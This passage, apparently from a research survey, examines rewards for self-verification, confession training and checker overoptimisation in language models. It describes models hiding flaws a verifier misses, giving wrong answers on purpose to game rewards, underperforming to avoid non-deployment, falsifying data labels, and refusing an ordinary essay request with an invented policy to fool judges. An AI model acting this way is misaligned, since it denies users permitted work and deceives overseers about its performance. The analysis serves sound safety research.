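| In the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

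The assistant's own feedback produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan conclude that most of that gain comes from the loop itself, and that the trained verifier matters more when the assistant can keep using it to revise. Developers who want an assistant that answers well in one attempt may therefore get most of the benefit without training a separate verifier.

Training in the loop also taught the assistant to use feedback. With the same number of solutions per problem, this assistant did better by revising its solutions than by writing independent ones and letting the verifier choose among them. The opposite was true of the assistant trained only with ordinary reinforcement learning.

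### The need for known answers

Every method here requires a way to check during training whether an answer is right. SCoRe and S²R compare answers with known solutions or run tests, and Self-Trained Verification also gives the teacher a reference. Even the version with self-written feedback needs the correct final answer for its reward. Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation of PAG, which they cannot apply to tasks without such an answer. *CoVerRL* (2026) tries to train self-verification and self-correction without labels, which it describes as rarely explored.

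Once trained, the models do not need known answers, so a habit of checking learned from mathematics could carry over to other questions. Ma and colleagues found some sign of this. After their model was fine-tuned on mathematics, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 61.6% on a logic test and from 88.7% to 90.8% on questions that require combining several facts. But these questions also have definite answers, and the experiment does not show whether the model would remove a false date from a biography. Wu and Raghunathan also leave open whether their method works for open-ended reasoning.

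For factual prose, developers could check each claim against search results instead of using a known answer. The assistant would then be rewarded for a second attempt that passes this check, even if it contains false claims that the check missed.

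## Rewarding an accurate score of one's own answer

A program can check a second attempt against a known answer, but this doesn't work for mathematical proofs, because every step has to hold and two correct proofs of the same theorem may have little in common. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to score proofs. They also rewarded the proof-writing model for scoring its own work accurately, which encourages it to report gaps instead of hiding them.

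### A verifier trained on expert scores

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of a proof, listing any errors, and to finish with a score. Its reward was

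format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. The format term is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. If the expert gave a proof 0 and the verifier gives it 0.5, the verifier earns 0.5.

This reward depends only on the score, not on the errors listed in the analysis. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert scores the proof 0. A verifier that misses this error but objects to a correct line elsewhere can also score the proof 0 and earn the full reward. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in reward models, which can choose the better of two answers for the wrong reason.

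### Checking the verifier's analysis

To discourage such false alarms, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to check whether the errors in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. Experts rated a set of analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. An analysis gets a rating of 0 if all the errors it reports are false and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all of them are real, the score fits them and the analysis contains no other misstatements.

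The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating, m:

format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

In the example, m is 0, so the verifier no longer gets any reward for giving the right score but inventing an error. On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both these ratings and the reward, so experts might have found a smaller improvement. Wu and Raghunathan saw little benefit from a similar reward, but their meta-verifier had no special training.

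The meta-verifier does not check for missed errors. It is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. Only the comparison with the expert's score penalises the verifier for missing errors.

### The generator's reward

The third model, the generator, writes the proofs. When Shao and colleagues prompted it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. It could improve a proof after the verifier pointed out the errors, but it did not assess its own proofs as strictly as the verifier did.

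They therefore trained the generator to write a proof followed by an assessment in the verifier's format. The verifier scores the proof and also acts as meta-verifier for the assessment. The generator's reward is

format × ( 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m )

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for the same proof, and m is the rating of the generator's assessment. The table gives the reward when the format term and m are both 1.

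| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatally flawed) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 (fatally flawed) | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0 (fatally flawed) | 1 | 0 |

The generator receives 0.24 more reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for denying it, and another 0.76 for repairing it. A generator that can write a sound proof therefore gains nothing by inserting an error and reporting it. Its best strategy is to find and fix as many errors as it can before it answers, then report any that remain.

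The generator's prompt contains the scoring rules. It describes the worst possible response as a wrong solution presented as correct, and adds the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" The warning is true only if the verifier detects the error.

### When the verifier misses the flaw

Suppose the generator has detected a fatal gap in its own proof, perhaps because it failed to prove a lemma and asserted it instead. If the verifier misses the gap, it gives the proof a score of 1. Shao and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their formula gives the reward. The table again assumes that m is 1, meaning that the meta-verifier accepts the generator's assessment.

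| Generator's own score | Verifier finds the gap | Verifier misses the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hides it) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (calls it minor) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 (admits it) | 0.24 | 0.76 |

A generator that fully admits a gap earns 0.24 more than if it had hidden the gap when the verifier finds it, and 0.24 less when the verifier misses it. If the verifier finds the gap with probability p, admitting it earns an average of 0.24p + 0.76(1 − p) and hiding it earns 1 − p, so admitting it earns more only if p is above 0.5. Changing the weights would not move this threshold, because a larger weight on self-assessment raises the gain from admitting a detected gap and the loss from admitting an undetected one by the same amount.

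The reward thus trains the generator to predict the verifier's score, which is the same as honesty only where the verifier is reliable. (Confession training instead rewards the report separately from the answer.) The conflict may arise less often than the table suggests, because each generator starts as a copy of the verifier and probably misses many of the same flaws, which it then cannot disclose.

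Some fatal errors get past even very strict checking. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that relied on a false claim about symmetry and reached a result that a counterexample refutes. Three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each graded the proof eight times, and all 24 grades were full marks. With such a verifier, DeepSeek's formula would have given a generator a lower reward for reporting the error than for not mentioning it.

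### Replacing the experts' labels

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports errors, the meta-verifier checks several times whether they are real. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
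3. The proof receives the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided that enough valid analyses support that score. If no analysis finds a real error, the proof receives a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Repeated checks help with errors that the verifier catches only occasionally. If each analysis has a 10% chance of detecting an error, eight independent analyses will all miss it 43% of the time, but 64 will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. The method also relies on meta-verification being easier than finding an error from scratch.

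In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no agreement rate. Running more analyses does not help if the verifier can never detect a particular error. The procedure would label a proof containing that error as sound, and the next verifier would learn to accept such proofs.

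A stricter verifier also rejects more correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues tested several rules on 300 difficult proofs, using three other AI models to decide which proofs were correct. With the original Nemotron 3 Ultra, requiring full marks from all eight judgments accepted 32% of the flawed proofs and rejected 23% of the correct ones. Requiring 16 unanimous judgments from two specially trained versions accepted only 1.1% of the flawed proofs but rejected 81% of the correct ones. The stricter rule suits a search that can keep revising a rejected proof, but in training it would often deny the generator reward for a correct one.

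### How well the generator performed

DeepSeek's own verifier graded some of the results, and mathematicians graded the others.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition | Higher average scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Proofs improved with repeated self-review | DeepSeek's verifier |
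| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, an American undergraduate competition | 118 of 120 points | Experts |

The self-review test is the most relevant to error correction. The generator wrote a proof, assessed it and revised it up to seven times, stopping early if it gave itself a perfect score. The average score rose substantially as the researchers allowed more revisions. They also ran 32 separate attempts at each problem, and the proof that the generator rated highest scored well above the average. These results show that the generator had learned to predict the verifier's scores and to write proofs that it scored highly. They are weaker evidence that the proofs were correct, because the generator was trained against the same kind of verifier that scored them.

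The competition results do not have this problem, but they took far more computation. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In every round, it revised each of the 64 best proofs using eight analyses, producing up to 512 new proofs. It stopped after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 checks. The system scored 118 points on the Putnam, where the top human score was 90. According to Shao and colleagues, when the generator did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. An assistant that did this for users would be useful even when its answers were wrong.

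None of these tests isolates the effect of the self-assessment reward, because Shao and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical generator on proof scores alone. Moshkov and colleagues came closer to that design by largely copying DeepSeek's reward but changing the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0, which removed the self-assessment term. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at IMO 2026 under the official graders, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The term is therefore not essential for writing good proofs, at least when a panel of models checks each one. They did not train a version that kept the term, so we don't know whether it would have helped.

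The official grades from the same competition also provide a check on AI verifiers. The system's verifiers and a separate jury of AI models both put its total at about 32 points, two more than the official score. The extra points came from flawed proofs of Problems 3 and 6, to which the official graders gave only one point each.

Other projects have reused DeepSeek's checking methods. The 2025 technical report on *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a general-purpose version that adopted the proof-training techniques and reached the gold-medal threshold at IMO 2025. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a model trained with DeepSeekMath-V2 as its reward model, which scored each proof either 0 or 1. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a meta-verifier rewards a new proof verifier for analyses that agree with those of experts. This verifier outperformed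 GPT-5.5 when it checked each proof eight times and the results had to be unanimous.

### Comparing rewards with and without self-assessment

Problems with known answers make it easier to measure what the extra reward contributes. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to solve a mathematics problem and then judge their own answer in the same response. A right answer earned 1 if the model judged it right and 0.5 otherwise. A wrong answer earned 0.25 if the model judged it wrong and 0 otherwise.

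The table compares this combined reward with a reward for right answers alone, using average scores on five mathematics tests. The scores for the models rewarded only for right answers come from an earlier paper by another group.

| Qwen2.5 model | Correct verdicts, answer reward | Correct verdicts, combined reward | Right answers, answer reward | Right answers, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
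| 1.5B | 26.8% | 79.8% | 24.0% | 26.6% |
| 3B | 35.8% | 77.0% | 32.5% | 33.9% |
| 7B | 46.6% | 73.7% | 41.7% | 44.1% |

The models trained only on answers judged their own work correctly just slightly more often than they solved the problem. A model that calls nearly everything correct, as DeepSeek's generator did, would show this pattern.

The combined reward greatly improved the verdicts, but some of the high scores are weak evidence that a model can recognise its errors. On the difficult AIME problems, the smallest model gave correct verdicts 91.7% of the time, but it solved only 4.6% of the problems, so calling every answer wrong would have scored 95.4%. The largest model's result on MATH500 is better evidence. It gave correct verdicts on 88.3% of the problems, while calling every answer right would have scored 77.4%, so it had learned to recognise many of its errors.

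The share of correct answers rose by only 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. Part of this gain came from another change to the training, which periodically reset the starting model used for the drift penalty. Without the resets, the gain was 0.8 to 1.6 points.

Chen and colleagues rewarded models only for judging their own solutions and found a larger effect on answers in a small model. Qwen2.5-3B solved 65.6% of MATH500 after this training and 59.6% after ordinary training on answers. As with the larger model, the 59.6% baseline looks weak, because Pan and colleagues list 61.0% for this model before either kind of training.

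### Wrong answers on purpose

The balance between the reward for an answer and the reward for scoring it accurately matters. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, outline objects and operate phone apps, and to give each answer a score between 0 and 1. At first they added the two rewards together, and the models learned to give obviously wrong answers with very low scores.

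The next table shows why. It rescales each reward to a maximum of 1 and assumes full marks for the format and the written assessment.

| Answer and self-assessment | Shao and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues, simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, judged right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, judged wrong | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, judged wrong | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, judged right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

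Under the simple sum, a wrong answer that the model correctly scores as wrong earns as much as a right answer that it scores incorrectly. Obvious mistakes are easy to score, so a model can reliably earn half the maximum by submitting one. DeepSeek's weights reduce this incentive but do not remove it on very hard problems. A generator with a 10% chance of writing a sound proof earns 0.1 on average by attempting one and scoring it as sound, and 0.24 by submitting an obvious failure and scoring it as a failure.

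Qiu and colleagues solved the problem by separating the rewards, much as SCoRe does for its two attempts. The reward for the answer affected only the text of the answer, and the reward for the self-score affected only the score. The model then gains nothing by making a deliberate mistake, because the reward for an accurate self-score cannot make the wrong answer more likely.

The researchers also had to keep the scores informative. When they rewarded the model simply for correct verdicts, within 17 training steps it was giving nearly every answer a score of 1, because most of the answers that earned the reward were right. They instead rewarded it for scoring right answers above wrong answers to the same question.

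When giving a single answer, the finished models were about as accurate as models with ordinary training. On MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about images, they scored 62.4% and 62.2% respectively. Using the self-scores to pick the highest-scored of eight answers raised accuracy to 65.0%, compared with 62.9% for a majority vote over eight answers from the ordinary model. On a test of operating Android apps, the corresponding figures were 72.7% and 70.8%.

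Separate rewards also worked better for training a checker of images. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to judge whether an image matched its description and to draw a box around any error. A simple rule scored each box against the correct one, so the training did not need a model as meta-verifier. Multiplying this score by the reward for the verdict, much as DeepSeek does for proofs, barely improved the verdicts. With the scores multiplied, the checker received no reward for locating an error unless its verdict was also right, so it could learn little from the boxes early in training.

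### Agents that predict failure

For an agent, the equivalent of scoring an answer is predicting whether its actions will succeed. Training agents to do this has had mixed results. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), agents playing a text game became better at estimating their chances but completed 18.9–20.3% of tasks, compared with 20.1% before training. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Their average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8.2% and 16.3%, while the success rate for individual steps was 5.7%. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) reports that training on the gap between predicted and actual success improved both task performance and the accuracy of the predictions, including on a multi-turn personal assistant task.

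A program can check the outcomes of all these tasks. No published work appears to have used the combined reward for open-ended chat, although the formula could use a score from any checker, including one that looks up factual claims. An assistant that knew it had invented a date would then gain from admitting it only if the checker was likely to find the error anyway.

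## Rewarding an honest report of errors separately from the answer

DeepSeekMath-V2 combines the reward for a proof with the reward for scoring it, so a generator can lose reward by admitting a flaw that the verifier missed. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that keeps the two rewards separate. The assistant first answers the user and then, on request, writes a "confession" that lists where the answer fell short. The confession earns a reward for honesty alone, and admitting a fault does not lower the answer's usual reward.

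The training is meant to reveal errors through confessions, which users or developers can use to identify answers to distrust. It is not meant to make the answers more accurate.

### How confession training works

Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI added confessions to the ordinary reinforcement learning of GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5:

1. The model answers a prompt and earns a reward for correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and so on.
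2. For some prompts, a system message then asks the model for a confession about its answer.
3. The model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It says whether the answer met each of them and gives its evidence, then lists anything that was uncertain or a difficult judgement call.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession. It considers whether the list is complete, whether the analysis is accurate and whether the confession mentions the uncertainties.
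5. Training uses this score to adjust only the confession.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model wrote that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it would approximate them. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could persuade a careless grader that the counts were right. In its confession, the model wrote that it had described the sport as requested but had failed to meet the word counts, and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

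The reward model scores the confession on the evidence the assistant gives, so no one needs to know in advance whether the answer is right. Developers can therefore use the method on open-ended requests, where the rewards in SCoRe and similar methods are unavailable. But a convincing false confession may also earn a high score.

### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that were designed to provoke bad behaviour and were not used in its training. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, lists 12 tests. They covered following instructions, resisting attempts to bypass safety rules, answering accurately and handling an impossible request to write a program that takes essentially no time to run. In 11 of the tests, when the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time.

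OpenAI gives an average "false negative" rate of 4.4%, meaning that in 4.4% of all responses the model broke an instruction and did not confess. The share of failures that went unreported depends on how often the model failed. If it failed in 40% of responses, about one failure in nine would have gone unreported, compared with nearly half if it failed in only 10%.

The results for invented facts are more informative. The table shows percentages of all responses, averaged over five tests. The published figures add up to 95.3%, so calculations from them are approximate.

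| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a fact | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not invent a fact | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to inventing a fact in about 93% of the responses where it had done so, and in about 21% of those where it had not. A developer who withheld every response with a confession would cut the share of invented facts among the responses users see from 44% to about 6%, but would also lose about a fifth of the responses that contained no invented fact.

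False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. Suppose 5% of answers contain an invented fact and the model confesses at the same rates. Out of 1,000 answers, it would confess correctly on about 47 and falsely on about 196, so about four in five confessions would be wrong. The rates may well differ outside these tests, but confessions that are useful on very difficult prompts could be mostly wrong on easy ones.

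### What the training changed

Before this light training, GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well when asked, and the researchers describe the improvement from the training as modest.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. Another model judged whether each confession attributed a failed objective to the bad behaviour, mentioned the behaviour elsewhere, expressed uncertainty about it, ignored it or denied it. Training made little difference when the confessing model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to report a failed objective instead of saying it was unsure.

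The results were worse on one test, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, the model was less likely to admit fully that it had underperformed on purpose. Barak and colleagues found that most of these cases were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

It is not clear that the training made the model more honest. The tests gave it reasons to misbehave in its answer, but not necessarily to lie about the misbehavior afterwards. The researchers examined failed confessions from before and after training and found no deliberate omissions. The training may only have made the confessions more thorough. The reward model tended to score longer confessions higher, and false admissions rose slightly on some tests. A more thorough report is still useful for finding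 errors, but these results don't show that the method would work on a model that was trying to hide something.

### Errors the model does not notice

Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from errors the model had not noticed. In the chef example, the model knew it had not counted the words. But if it mistakenly believes that a treaty was signed in 1648, it can honestly report that the date is correct.

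A factual error can be a guess or a false belief that the model holds with confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that training encourages assistants to guess when they are unsure, and a confession could reveal such a guess in its list of uncertainties. It is much less likely to reveal a confident false belief, so developers still need outside evidence for those errors, such as search results or a test.

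Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may have an advantage over an outside checker when reporting on its own work, because it can draw on the internal calculations that produced the answer, including any it never put into words. They have not yet tested whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own answers than for another model's.

In many preliminary tests, a monitoring model detected what had influenced an answer less well from the confession than from the answering model's written reasoning, though in some cases the confession helped. Many of these tests concerned the influence of a hint or bias rather than wrongdoing, so they did not suit confessions well. A confession also follows a fixed structure, so the model may not mention a problem it wasn't asked about.

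### Whether rewarding admissions encourages errors

One objection is that rewarding a model for admitting errors teaches it to make subtle ones. The model earns full reward for the answer if nobody notices the error, and a reward for honesty if it points the error out.

When one reward covers both the answer and the admission of errors, a model may give wrong answers on purpose, as Qiu and colleagues' models did.

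Separate rewards remove this incentive, as they did for Qiu and colleagues. Suppose the grader misses a bug in an answer and gives it a reward of 1, and an honest confession then gets another 1. Training compares the answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, and the confession's reward only with those of other confessions, so rewarding the confession doesn't make the buggy answer more likely.

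The other half of the objection still holds. The grader missed the bug and gave the answer full reward, and the confession does not change that reward. The model therefore has as much incentive to write answers that merely look right as it would without confession training. Developers could try to remove this incentive by lowering the answer's reward when the model admits an error, but that would give it a reason not to admit errors.

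Confession training could also affect the answers indirectly, because the same network writes both the answers and the confessions. OpenAI trained a control model without confessions but did not report in its announcement how the two models' answers compared.

### Whether honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward

Even with separate rewards, a model might learn to write false confessions that satisfy the reward model. Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is usually easier. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. In its confession, the model can either deny cheating or show how it cheated. If a denial also has a 50% chance of succeeding, an honest confession earns more whenever the reward model accepts true admissions more than half the time. The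 reward model should be able to do this easily, because it only has to check the one trick that the model describes.

The general condition is

P(reward model accepts a true admission) > P(reward model accepts a false denial)

OpenAI tested this argument by training a model on writing tasks like the chef's letter, using a weak judge to score both its answers and its confessions. The judge was bad at counting words, so the model learned to trick it with false word counts, and the judge became less accurate at detecting wrong answers as training continued. The confessions still improved, and by the end the model admitted to nearly all of its failures.

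This is the best evidence for separate rewards, because the same training made the answers more deceptive and the confessions more honest. It also shows that confessions do not prevent bad answers. But the researchers did not repeat the experiment without rewarding confessions. A model that has learned a trick may be better at recognising it, so the confessions might have become somewhat more honest even without the reward.

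The argument is also weaker for errors that are hard to detect. Suppose an assistant has misread a statistical table in a way that few people would spot. If the reward model detects the omission only 1% of the time but wrongly marks 5% of true admissions as inaccurate, a confession that leaves out the error succeeds 99% of the time and an honest one only 95%. An assistant could also earn a good score by admitting a few trivial faults and leaving out the serious one. As remedies, OpenAI's researchers are exploring heavy penalties for such omissions and a reward model with more computing power than the assistant.

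### When training rewards only the answer

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would keep admitting its failures without a reward for doing so. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to report failed attempts at an arithmetic game in which it must combine four numbers to reach a target. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only correct solutions, and repeated this training 20 times.

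The runs produced models that solved similar shares of the problems (34% to 49%) but admitted very different shares of their failures (26% to 90%). In the remaining failures, the models either stopped without comment or presented a wrong solution as correct.

Tiny differences in training greatly changed how often models admitted their failures. In the most extreme case, Feng and colleagues continued training ten times from the same halfway point, changing only the random sampling of later answers. The ten models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. They found a similar spread when they taught a model the phrase "Thanks for the question" without a rule for when to use it. When they gave a clear rule, nearly every run followed it perfectly. Admissions of failure therefore seem to vary because the reward doesn't determine when a model should make them, not because models have a particular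 tendency to hide mistakes.

The experiment also shows a disadvantage of putting the admission inside the answer. GRPO makes all the text of a failed solution less likely, including an honest admission at the end that it failed. In three pairs of runs, exempting the admission from this penalty raised the rate of admissions by an average of 19 percentage points. Later experiments with more runs did not show that the exemption reliably made the rates more consistent.

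A direct reward can increase admissions, but only if the model still produces some. In programming experiments, Feng and colleagues found that a reward could not bring back admissions that had vanished from the model's sampled answers. Developers who plan to reward admissions should therefore start before the model stops making them.

As an alternative, the researchers penalised the model for drifting from its starting version, but only on failed answers in the correct format. In the arithmetic game, this roughly halved the variation in admission rates between runs of the small model, but also lowered its accuracy somewhat. With a 7-billion-parameter model, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and accuracy rose by about 7 points. These are small models on narrow tasks, and a few other model families did not show the same large variation, so the problem may not affect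 every assistant.

### From factual mistakes to hidden objectives

OpenAI trained confessions on many kinds of task. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) used only simple factual questions, then tested whether the habit of admitting mistakes carried over to more serious behaviour. Its method is called self-report fine-tuning.

The researchers wrote 385 school-level questions and made two training examples from each, one where the assistant gave the right answer and one where it gave a wrong answer. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied honestly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 770 examples, including the wrong answers.

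For the test, the researchers gave the model an ordinary task and a second one to keep secret. While booking travel, for example, it had to choose only American Airlines flights, even when they cost far more. Afterwards they asked whether it had a hidden objective. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98, and claimed to have one at most 1% of the time when it had none. Further questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

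The fine-tuned model still carried out its secret tasks as often as before, so this method too reveals bad behaviour without preventing it.

Two further experiments help explain the result. In the first, Li and colleagues trained the model on the admissions but not on the wrong answers that came before them, and most of the benefit disappeared. The original model already judged such answers honestly 99% of the time, so this training had little dishonesty to correct. Self-report training may therefore work best when the model would otherwise be dishonest.

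In the second, they used difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to say that its answers were false, which was correct but contradicted its beliefs, largely removed the benefit, while training it to say they were true restored much of it. The habit of reporting its own beliefs, even mistaken ones, had carried over. This kind of honesty helps a developer discover an action the model has concealed, but not an error it has failed to notice.

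Some of the improvement may also have come from the model becoming less obedient. After fine-tuning, it followed system instructions over conflicting user requests only 61% of the time, down from 72%. The secret tasks came with instructions not to reveal them, so a less obedient model would confess more often. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause. In addition, the objectives came from written instructions, and a model might be less able to describe an objective it had acquired during training.

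Researchers at Anthropic also found that self-report training could carry over to new situations. The training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five tests, three of which used models trained to lie. They then tried to create a special section of the response in which the model would always be honest, an idea close to OpenAI's confessions. This worked no better than training the assistant to be more honest in general and then asking it to use the section. OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge is more encouraging, but the two teams used different models and training, and the value of a separate section for honesty remains uncertain.

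### Reporting without being asked

A confession depends on someone asking for it, but Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool at the moment they secretly misbehaved. With GPT-4.1, this reduced the rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%. Across 15 types of task outside the training data, the method did better than monitoring by a separate model of similar ability. It also carried over from misbehaviour that the researchers had requested to misbehaviour that they had not. The study was of covert misbehaviour, which an agent is more likely to recognise than an honest mistake.

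OpenAI does not appear to have announced that any released model was trained to write confessions. Its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra lists confessions as a possible way to monitor future models, along with methods that examine a model's internal activity. Such methods are needed more now because Astra's written reasoning gives less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

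Astra is more truthful about its work than GPT-5.6 Sol. On programming tasks chosen to encourage dishonesty, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra, and when a search tool was broken, it failed to mention the problem ten times as often. OpenAI changed many parts of Astra's training, so these improvements are not evidence that confessions work.

Asking a released model about its mistakes still does not always get an honest answer. In tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the testers asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *Not solved* that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data.

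## What goes wrong when the assistant is optimised against its checker

A checker's score is a proxy for correctness, and training raises it in whatever way is easiest. Often that means making fewer mistakes. But the assistant can also shift towards mistakes the checker misses, keep the mistakes both models share, or add text that makes it look as if it has checked its work.

### A worse checker with the same test score

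Suppose an assistant gets 80% of its answers right. Its checker rejects 5% of the right answers and misses 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts 760 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so 2.6% of the accepted answers are wrong.

Training rewards those 20 answers as much as the other 760. The assistant may therefore start to make more of the kinds of errors the checker misses, perhaps wrong dates instead of faulty arithmetic. The table shows what happens if this continues until the checker misses half of the errors.

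| Out of 1,000 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 100 |
| Share of all answers accepted | 78% | 86% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 2.6% | 11.6% |

The assistant is still right 80% of the time, but its average reward has risen from 0.78 to 0.86. If developers test the checker again on the original answers, it scores the same as before, because those answers contain the old mix of errors. A real improvement in the assistant's accuracy can also hide the problem. If its accuracy had risen to 85%, 8.5% of the accepted answers would be wrong, more than three times the original rate.

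Flaws in a checker do damage when they favour a particular kind of answer, because the assistant can learn to produce more of that kind. Some other flaws are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a checker still ranks answers correctly if it overrates them all by the same amount.

### Measuring overoptimisation

The standard measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised GPT-3 assistants against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

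The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the assistant and its starting version. The number α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it disappears. The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and at 2.7 times that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. A penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

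Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length is no longer useful. If the reward model's errors were only random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the reward model's score but would not fall.

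### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with generative judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to predict these scores and then trained three small assistants against those judges.

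When a judge gave its score without reasoning first, the assistants eventually earned almost full marks from it while their gold scores fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall. Neither a drift penalty nor giving the judge criteria for each question prevented it.

When the judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, the assistants' gold scores kept rising, which made the problem look solved, but the assistants were refusing requests and adding text to justify the refusals. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change, one assistant refused and said that platform policy did not allow it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned this exact request. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 or so answers they inspected.

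They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to counter this trick, but failed. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the assistant, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing test, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Developers often use a stronger model to test an assistant trained against a weaker one, but this result shows that the same trick can also work on the stronger model.

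A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test did not predict how it would perform in training. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

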